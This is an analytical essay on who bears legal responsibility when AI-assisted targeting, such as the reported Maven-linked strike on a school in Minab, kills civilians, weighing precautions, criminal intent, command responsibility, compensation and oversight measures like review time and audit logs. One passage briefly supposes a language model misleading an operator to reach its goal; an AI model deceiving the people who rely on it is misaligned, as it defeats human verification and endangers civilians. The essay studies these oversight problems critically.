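Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful military one. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds all states. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* notes that since 2023 the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has called feasible precautions "a legal requirement".

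"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances of the attack. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) says this depends on the information, time for verification and technical means available. A crew defending a ship from a missile can therefore lawfully check less than planners who choose a building from a list. The Minab school was a fixed site that American forces could observe, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become civilian. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* finds it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with doing "everything feasible", and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also finds a failure to take all feasible precautions.

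The duty also applies to the people who plan the attack, so this definition does not necessarily help an army that hurries its operators. An operator with 20 seconds can check very little, but if the commander could have allowed ten minutes for each target, ten minutes of checking was arguably feasible for the army. The commander may then have failed to do everything feasible, even if the operator did everything possible in the time given.

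In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that commanders must now verify the AI system as well as the target. Commanders who attack from a distance have long relied on intelligence from other people, and the law already expects them to assess its reliability. When software classifies buildings or selects the images an analyst sees, it helps produce that intelligence and can introduce an error long before anyone approves a strike. Gbele concludes that a human decision-maker does not satisfy Article 57 if an opaque or poorly tested system shaped the information behind the decision.

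This seems a modest extension of the older duty. A commander who would ask how an informant knows something should also ask how often the software is wrong and how old its data is. But an operator cannot test a neural network during a shift, so the people who prepare the system for use have to do most of this checking.

Marta Bo, an international lawyer, writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that targeting platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt staff to check it against newer images. If planners used such a platform for the Minab strike and did not set it up to do this, she argues, that failure would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

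*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review said that overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts had contributed to the strike. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Palantir's Maven software to flag outdated intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The account does not show that Maven chose the school. But if it is accurate, staff relied on a safeguard without checking that it existed, which is the kind of failure Gbele's argument covers.

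### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

For most war crimes, prosecutors must prove what the accused intended or knew. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller distinguishes three states of mind. Someone who uses a weapon to commit a war crime acts with intent. Someone who is virtually certain that a war crime will result acts with knowledge, and someone who is aware that one could result is reckless. Criminal lawyers usually add that the risk must be unjustified, since almost any attack carries some risk to civilians. A negligent person is unaware of a risk that they should have noticed.

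The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, but customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness. Under Article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required state of mind. Heller explains that if a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, no court can convict the soldier of a war crime, even if that belief was grossly negligent.

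Under a related rule, courts judge commanders on the information available to them at the time, not on what investigators discover later. Lawyers often trace this rule to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary.

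*When Intelligence Fails* explains that, in the United States' view, an attacker complies with the rule against targeting civilians by acting on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the attack lawful, although it may still protect the attacker from conviction.

A report that an operator could not have found in the 20 seconds they had may still count as information available to the commander, because the commander could have ordered a longer review.

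Suppose an operator spends 20 seconds on Christo's file, confirms that he is a man and approves a strike, and Christo turns out to be a civilian. The operator might not know how often the system is wrong, or might know that one in ten of its proposals is wrong.

| Standard | Unaware of the error rate | Knows the error rate is 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute) | Not guilty, because of a mistake of fact | Probably not guilty, because a mistake was possible but far from certain |
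| Recklessness, where customary law accepts it | Not guilty, unless the operator noticed some other warning | Possibly guilty, if the risk was unjustified |
| Dereliction of duty (US military law) | Possibly guilty, if the operator neglected a duty to check more | Possibly guilty, with stronger evidence of neglect |

A prosecutor could try to prove knowledge by looking at the operator's whole shift. If the operator approves 50 targets that each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the errors are independent and the review catches none of them, the chance that at least one target is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. The operator can be practically certain of approving an attack on a wrong target during that shift, without knowing which one. The defence would reply that the crime consists of directing a particular attack at civilians, and that the operator thought each target was probably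 a fighter. That reply seems stronger under the Rome Statute. Otherwise almost anyone who fought for long enough would be guilty, because they would be nearly certain to make an honest mistake.

The repetition matters more for recklessness. An operator who takes a one-in-ten risk 50 times, without asking for a better check, has had 50 chances to notice that the risk was avoidable. Whether the risk was unjustified still depends on the consequences of waiting. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the treaty does not set a percentage at which doubt begins.

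Under the mistake-of-fact rule, an operator who never asks about the system's error rate is safer from prosecution than one who asks and carries on. Dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the US military's legal code, partly corrects this because it covers negligence. *When Intelligence Fails* describes it as the most realistic charge for Minab. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

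This offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a contractor's engineers. Liability also depends on what the person's duty was. If a unit prescribes a 20-second check, an operator who carries it out has arguably done their duty, and a prosecutor would do better to investigate whoever prescribed the check.

### The dispute over recklessness at Minab

Lawyers who agree that the strike broke the rules disagree about whether it could be a war crime. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that an error caused by an old database falls well short of intentionally attacking civilian objects, because nobody involved appears to have known that the building was a school. In the Asser Institute interview, Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo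 thinks the failure was so apparent that those responsible would find it hard to deny that they had at least consciously accepted the risk.

Bo's inference is more convincing for recklessness than for intent. Officers who trusted an old entry may have known that some entries were wrong, but their carelessness is poor evidence that they wanted to attack children. *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* argues that killing civilians recklessly, or even through gross negligence, could be a war crime. The gross negligence claim is hard to reconcile with Heller's account, in which an honest mistake is a defence however negligent it was.

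These analyses predate a report, relayed by The New Arab in July, that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If the report is right, it strengthens the case that those officials were reckless, because they knew that some targets might be out of date. It does not show that they knew about this building, and it does little to show that an operator who never saw the warnings was reckless.

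The defence of mistake could also fail partway through an attack. *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the school compound, although other accounts give different numbers. If officers learned from the first impact that children were inside and then fired another missile, they could no longer claim that they thought the building was military. If someone had programmed all the missiles in advance, the question would be why the plan left no opportunity to reassess.

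### When the operator was deceived

Criminal law has a rule for people who are tricked into committing a crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. Common-law lawyers call the deceived person an innocent agent. For example, if a courier unknowingly delivers a bomb, the law treats the bomber as having delivered it. Similarly, if an intelligence officer deliberately lists a hospital as a barracks and an operator approves the strike in good faith, the officer is the perpetrator and the operator has a defence of mistake.

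In that case, the law supports the view that a deceived operator is not to blame. But the rule requires a guilty person behind the deception. Heller notes that nearly all legal scholars think autonomous weapons cannot form criminal intent or be punished. When software wrongly rates Christo as a fighter and no human intended the error, there is no perpetrator behind the operator. Even if a language model misled the operator to achieve a goal it had been given, a court would presumably treat this as an equipment fault. The operator would still have a defence of mistake, so deception by software can lead to an acquittal without making anyone else guilty.

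Harder cases arise when someone knew about a fault but did not intend anyone to die from it. In an example from Heller, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer had seen it do so in tests. Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there is no accountability gap.

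Charging the programmer with aiding a crime is difficult because an aider normally helps someone else commit a crime, and the officer's honest mistake was not one. If the officer is instead treated as an innocent agent, the programmer becomes the perpetrator, and under the Rome Statute the prosecution would have to prove intent and knowledge. A programmer who knows that the weapon sometimes confuses uniforms does not necessarily know that it will kill policemen in a particular attack. Neither does a contractor who knows that a green box marked "confirmed" makes operators too confident. Such a contractor may be reckless, but is unlikely to have intended the deaths.

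Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse each time the system fails. Heller points out that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has acted unpredictably, especially in a way that broke the law of war, could hardly plead ignorance when it does so again. The same would apply to anyone who keeps a targeting system in service after learning that it misleads operators.

### Command responsibility and the Blaškić standard

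Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly pointed to them.

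The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a stricter test for commanders in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the tribunal's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and required prosecutors to show that the commander actually had information that put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. The judges also wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

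A report that one proposal in ten is wrong would probably not meet this standard, because it shows that operators will make mistakes, not that they are committing crimes. A complaint that operators were approving targets they knew to be civilians would be different. The Rome Statute's test is broader because it covers commanders who should have known, which might include one who never asked what happens in a 20-second review. Malik and colleagues warn, however, that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. That excuse is weaker for a commander who has used a targeting system for weeks, because rejected proposals, complaints and investigations of earlier strikes can provide warnings.

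Under both standards, as Heller explains, command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every operator honestly believed that the targets were fighters, none of them committed a crime, and their commander cannot be guilty of failing to stop them. Keeping operators ignorant can therefore protect the commander as well. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for the commander's own acts, such as knowingly passing civilians' names to operators who trusted the list.

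*When Intelligence Fails* doubts that command responsibility would work for Minab, because no evidence showed that commanders had received a specific warning about the school. But it applies the "consciously disregarded" test, which the Rome Statute reserves for civilian superiors, and the test for military commanders is easier to meet. Even so, prosecutors would first have to show that a subordinate committed a crime, and a chain of honest mistakes would not be one.

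Prosecutors would not always need the subordinate's name. Heller cites another Yugoslavia tribunal judgment, in the case of Naser Orić, which held that it can be enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. That could matter for the anonymous accounts of Lavender, which describe a practice without identifying the officers who approved particular strikes. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone in the unit had committed a crime.

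### Heller's case that AI may create no new gap

Heller answers Sparrow and other critics that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that exists when people fight without them. That gap is large. A bombardier is not a war criminal if wind unexpectedly carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby neighbourhood. The same is true of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, genuinely believing that they are Taliban fighters, and of a soldier who shoots a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade.

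Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding the responsible person among all those who built and used a system. There is no accountability gap if even one of them had the required state of mind, and the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one did. A machine may also keep a record of an order, which a soldier with a rifle would not.

Heller thinks the important question is whether machines will make unpunishable mistakes more often than people, and he expects that they will eventually make fewer. Soldiers get tired, panic, act on anger and see what they expect to see, and training only partly removes these weaknesses. Machines do not have them, and Heller thinks the technology is much more likely to improve than human judgement. He does not claim that current weapons follow the law as well as people do. If they eventually do,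 a ban intended to preserve accountability could lead to more civilian deaths while leaving just as many killings unpunished.

Heller's argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human mistakes in war are normally punished, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets without AI and 15 are wrong, but with AI it attacks 1,000 and 100 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15 to 10 percent, but the number of wrongful strikes that may go unpunished rises from 15 to 100. A supporter could reply that the army also hits 900 lawful targets instead of 85, which might shorten the war. Heller's comparison therefore needs to cover how many attacks an army makes with AI as well as how accurate they are.

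His argument is also about weapons that act without approval. An operator who approves an AI targeting system's proposals can still be tired, frightened or angry, so such a system has only some of the advantages he describes. The operator and the system together may be more accurate than either alone, but the experiments on deference give reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

### Bo's reply

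In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo replies to Heller that armies are combining people and machines rather than choosing between them, so human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. People choose the training data, label it and decide which behaviour marks someone as a fighter, and the system's output then influences the operator. A "forced error" is a person's final mistake that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. An operator makes one when they miss a civilian because the software left out the only evidence that the person was not a fighter. Counting that error as human would make the machine look better than it was.

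Bo adds that the evidence for a comparison is poor, partly because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. This weakens Heller's prediction more than his reasoning. Researchers could still compare an army's mistakes before and after it adopts AI, without attributing each one to a person or a machine, but they would need records that armies rarely publish.

The larger disagreement is over whether the law has to tolerate the existing gap in accountability. Bo attributes the gap partly to criminal law's focus on intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. Bo cites *Mistakes in War* (2024), in which Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan describe how responsibility can disappear inside a targeting process. For example, the analyst may think the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the estimate was sound. AI adds more people and stages to the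 process, so more people can honestly say the mistake happened elsewhere.

Bo expects criminal law to give more weight to omissions, such as failing to supervise a system, and to whether someone knowingly took a risk. It would also have to address which harms a developer or user could foresee. The operator who knew about the 10 percent error rate and the commander who set the 20-second limit could then be liable, even if neither wanted a civilian to die. When Bo replied in 2025, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so it was unclear how courts would handle such a case.

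A rule against failing to supervise could also make the operator a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, because supervision is officially their job. Bo warns that courts might misplace responsibility in this way. The rule would be fair only if prosecutors had to prove that the operator had the time and authority to supervise. If the operator lacked either, the rule could instead apply to the commander who failed to provide it.

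### State responsibility and "war torts"

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. It therefore does not matter whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) bases a similar conclusion on the commander's responsibility for authorising a weapon. It suggests treating future weapons that can change their own rules much like state organs.

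A state is also not responsible for an accident that broke no international rule, as Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. If a bomb falls on a family's house because of a fault that no reasonable inspection could have found, the family may have no claim against anyone.

Minab probably does not fall into this category. If the rule against attacking civilian objects depends only on what the building was, the United States broke it when the missile hit the school. If a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough, as the United States holds, it would have to argue that relying on an entry about ten years out of date was reasonable. It would also have to answer the charge that it failed to verify the target. On the reported facts, the United States is likely responsible under either reading.

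Even then, international law would not guarantee the families any money. Crootof has long argued for "war torts", a way to compensate civilians for accidental harm in war. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under this approach, the state would be liable for the harm, so the families would not have to prove what an analyst or a commander had in mind. Having to pay would also give armies a reason to prevent mistakes.

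Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) notes that regulation and the courts already give private firms in other industries reasons to act responsibly, so citing the safety record of self-driving cars to defend military AI is misleading. Crootof adds that American military contractors are shielded from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects.

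The United States sometimes pays voluntarily for its mistakes. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States nevertheless paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The Minab case is closely comparable because Centcom also relied on another agency's data. But China, as a powerful state, could press for payment, while the families in Minab would be seeking it from a government that had been at war with theirs.

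Compensation also has a weakness, because a rich state could treat the payments as a routine cost and change nothing. Crootof does not claim that compensation would eliminate accidents or prevent war crimes. The payments would be more useful if the state also had to explain each mistake, since a family could then learn why someone had approved the strike even when no one was guilty of a crime.

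## Whether more time, better information and better records can restore accountability

To explain a mistaken strike, a state needs an operator who had reasons for approving the target and a record of those reasons. Researchers and officials have proposed many measures to provide one or the other. Some give the operator knowledge, time or the power to refuse, while others leave a record for people to judge later. These measures can't replace one another. For example, a perfect log of Christo's case would not have helped the analyst read the intercepted message.

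### Tools that question the operator or the system

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that make it harder to defer to the system without thinking. One is a reflection machine, which is software that shows operators questions before they act on a recommendation. The questions might be why the system made the recommendation, what else could explain the evidence or what context is missing. In Christo's case, one might be what innocent reason a resident could have for passing the base three times.

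A defeater is information that alerts the operator to a possible flaw in the recommendation. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data, such as a warning that the software translates this dialect badly. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as records that Christo delivers bread to the base.

Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better at countering automation bias, because they show contrary evidence to people who might not have looked for it. The Minab case supports this, since senior officials reportedly ignored general alerts about old intelligence. A recent photograph of the play area, displayed beside the entry for a naval facility, would have been harder to ignore. But software can display only evidence someone has connected to it, and nobody had connected the analyst's 2019 note about the site.

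A good defeater also helps operators decide where to spend their time. Suppose an operator has 500 minutes for 100 proposals, ten of which are mistakes, and a defeater appears on eight of the mistakes and nine of the good targets. If the operator spends one minute on each of the 83 proposals without a warning, 417 minutes remain for the other 17, or almost 25 minutes each. If the defeater appears on 45 good targets instead of nine, the operator has about eight and a half minutes for each warning, and 85 percent of the warnings are false alarms.

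Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters could overload operators, who might start to dismiss them as a formality. Even the better defeater in this example gives no warning for two mistakes, and the operator, who has learned to relax when no warning appears, spends one minute on each.

It is too early to assume that either tool would work in a targeting cell, because Jovchevski and colleagues argue for them on conceptual grounds and did not test them. They cite research suggesting that reflection tools can strengthen people's critical thinking, but this does not show that operators would approve fewer wrong targets. They also accept that reflection machines need at least a little spare time, and that answering the questions could become routine. To keep that from happening, they propose unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the operator wrote. But they also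 warn that, over months, a user and a language model may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the user.

A second machine might also mislead the operator, as the first might. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine is less risky because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly convincing, since the choice of questions can steer people too. For example, an operator who answers many questions about a target's identity may stop considering who else is in the building.

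### Explanations and confidence scores

Showing operators an explanation along with the score may not help them catch the system's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting incorrect suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Earlier research also found that explanations tend to increase trust in a system. One possible reason is that software can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. For example, "He called four known fighters" is a reason to suspect Christo, but it may also be true of a fighter's cousin or the town's only mechanic.

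An explanation is informative if it gives the operator something to check. If the system identifies the four calls and provides the recordings, an analyst with a translator can find out whether Christo was discussing an attack or a gearbox. An explanation that only restates the conclusion may increase the operator's trust in the system without giving them any new information.

Confidence scores can help, because people tend to show more automation bias when a system doesn't tell them how confident it is in each case. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 proposals. If it displays 90 percent for all of them, the operator can't tell which to doubt. If it displays 98 percent for one half and 82 percent for the other, and both figures are accurate, nine of the ten mistakes are in the second half, so the operator knows where to look. However, it is difficult to confirm during a war that such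 figures are accurate.

Filler worries that a high confidence score can also give a commander moral cover. The commander may feel that the system has certified the risk as acceptable, and so not think of the killing as their own choice. Filler wants commanders to understand a system's training data, blind spots and typical failures before they authorise it, and argues that a commander who cannot explain when the system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". This standard is demanding, but an inquiry could clearly ask whether a commander had met it.

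### Staffing, caps and pauses

These displays do not help an operator who has no time to read them. Commanders can give operators more time by adding reviewers, capping the number of proposals each reviewer handles, or making the software wait before it accepts an approval.

Suppose 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts on a system that produces 1,000 proposals a day, and the army caps each reviewer at 24 proposals so that each proposal gets half an hour. They can review 480 a day. The army can add 22 reviewers, have the system propose fewer targets, or leave 520 proposals waiting. The waiting proposals endanger no civilians as long as nobody may strike an unreviewed target. But if software ranks the list, the software determines which targets people never consider, a version of the triage trap.

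Extra reviewers also have to be competent, and an army that has neglected targeting as a career cannot train specialists in a week. A cap gives reviewers more time but does not make them use it, since a reviewer could approve 24 targets in one hour and do nothing for the other eleven. A mandatory pause prevents that, but an operator can wait for a five-minute lock to expire without reading anything. Pauses are probably most useful when they come with a task, such as opening a recent image or writing down a reason for the approval.

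Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures:

- **System design:** designers should allow for the way people think under stress. The system should slow down the most serious decisions, flag situations in which operators are likely to rely on it too much, and leave out irrelevant detail.
- **Assigned responsibility:** armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design through to operation.
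- **Training:** courses should teach operators to question the system as well as to use it, and correct exaggerated beliefs that come from marketing. They should also address selective adherence, in which people follow advice only when it confirms what they already think.

Better design can give the operator time and knowledge. Training teaches operators how the system tends to fail, but not which of its current proposals is wrong. Assigning responsibility doesn't directly give the operator time or knowledge, although a commander who knows they will be held responsible for the pace has a reason to slow it down. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how much any of this would help.

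### What delay costs

Every check takes time, and military leaders often argue that they cannot spare it. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for the defence of North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. He said this would let machines do what they do best and let the military operate "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

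Filler makes the moral version of this argument. In Filler's view, commanders do not stay innocent by declining to use AI if they choose a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI option is available, because they accept avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety".

The argument is right about some targets. In the invented example of 100 proposals, careful review approved 88 good targets and two mistaken ones, while hurried review approved 81 good targets and seven mistaken ones. Even if some good targets escape or attack during the careful review, the careful operator still hits more of them as long as the army loses fewer than seven of the 88, or about 8 percent. Warehouses do not move, so careful review of them leads to more good strikes and fewer mistakes. But if the targets are rocket launchers and half of them fire before the review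 ends, the army stops 44 instead of 81. It avoids five wrongful strikes but lets 37 more launchers fire, and their rockets may hit civilians too.

A single speed limit for every target would therefore be a mistake. An army could require a long review for fixed sites and a short one for weapons about to fire, and make anyone who moves a target into the faster category record why. Filler's argument also applies only when the AI option is more precise, so an army that has never measured its system's errors cannot rely on that argument.

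### Whether a rejection has any effect

More time and better information achieve little if superiors ignore an operator's decision to reject the system's recommendation, or punish the operator for it. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament, writing about automated decisions in general, concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need genuine permission and practical power to act on their own judgement in the time available. In civilian life, people can often appeal against an automated decision that harms them, but Christo cannot appeal before the strike, so the operator's power to refuse matters even more.

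Institutions can weaken an operator's power to reject the system's advice without removing the reject button. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreeing with the system becomes burdensome if operators must justify it at length. An army could require a written reason for approvals as well as rejections. It could also change what it rewards. An Israeli source quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said of targeting staff, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

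Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for accuracy than when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. Other researchers doubt that accountability has this effect. If it does, accountability can be a cause of careful review as well as a result of it, but only when people are accountable for the right thing, such as accuracy. An operator who is accountable for the number of targets, for example, has a reason to approve more of them.

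An army could test whether its operators can really refuse by adding known mistakes to the queue, with a safeguard that stops the mistakes from reaching a weapon. It could then count how many mistakes the operators reject and how many of those rejections their superiors overrule. Sharing the results would also show operators how much their review catches, which would correct the false belief on which the deception argument depends.

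### Records for a later inquiry

Filler argues that audit trails can sharpen accountability but are not the same as accountability. They provide traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, using logs, the sources of its data and the steps it followed. Traceability alone does not make anyone answer for the result, but it gives others the evidence they need to hold a commander to account.

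Filler recommends logs that are hard to tamper with and that trace every death to the people who authorised the attack. The records should also identify who accepted each risk and who took each shortcut. Different records would answer different questions about Christo's case:

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The screen as the analyst saw it | Whether contrary evidence was visible | Whether the analyst understood it |
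| Files opened and time spent | Which evidence the analyst skipped | Whether the analyst read the rest |
| Earlier rejections and their outcomes | Whether refusing had any effect | Spoken pressure from superiors |
| Changes to thresholds and time limits | Who set the pace | Whether that person knew the risks |

A log that covered only the first two rows would be unfair to the analyst. It would show that they skipped evidence and approved the rating within three minutes, but not who set the limit or that the translator was away. The army would then have precise evidence against the person with the least control, so the audit trail could help create a moral crumple zone. Even a complete log can leave a technical accountability gap, because it may record every number in a neural network's calculation without providing a reason that anyone could assess.

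*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system of records for AI agents, with special provisions for defence. A register would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, and software would check the limits of the system's authority whenever it acted. If an army adapted this idea and a testing official approved a system for hour-long reviews, the software could block it from running with a three-minute limit. To use the shorter limit, somebody would have to change the authorisation under their own name. This could prevent failures in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked the combination of system and time limit.

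Someone independent also needs to read the records. Centcom planned the Minab strike and then held the investigators' findings for months, so the families might have learned nothing from better logs alone.

### What current rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains that commanders and operators must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These requirements set no minimum review time and do not list the evidence an operator must see.

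The directive is also poorly suited to targeting software because it governs weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, identifies a regulatory gap for AI that helps develop targets.

DiNapoli also wants the Pentagon to stop using the "loop" as a standard, partly because a person's place in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. Similarly, Christo's analyst is in the loop that approves the strike but outside the one that picked the target from among the town's residents. DiNapoli would replace the loop with meaningful human control, which people can exercise at several stages, including design.

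The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September). The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July.

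Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the requirement for human judgement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop systems, and controllers would receive adequate monitoring data. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and keep a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no minimum review time, so these provisions would improve knowledge, control and records more than they would increase the time for review. The office that would check whether the systems work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

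The UN has not set a minimum of time or information either. Its expert group on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment", which doesn't specify an amount. The group also deals mainly with weapons that attack without further approval, so targeting systems with a human in the loop largely fall outside its work. The November 2026 talks left open whether any future rules would be binding. General Assembly Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers military AI more broadly and affirms that international law applies to it, but the resolution is not binding and sets no minimum. The duty to verify targets is binding on armies, but it requires only what is feasible and doesn't specify an amount of time or information.

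Amoroso and colleagues call for a treaty covering military AI beyond autonomous weapons. It would build on the principle that people must be able to assess whether a system's inferences are true, form a considered judgement about its advice and evaluate the likely effects of following it. They acknowledge that rearmament and poor relations between the United States and China make such a treaty difficult, and suggest putting the same principle into national military manuals as a second-best option.

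A manual could be more specific than that. Requiring a minimum amount of information would be easier to justify than requiring a fixed number of minutes. For example, an army could forbid planned strikes on fixed sites unless a named person had examined an image taken within the past month. That rule would have required someone to look at the school in Minab again before the war, and an inquiry could quickly have found out whether anyone did.
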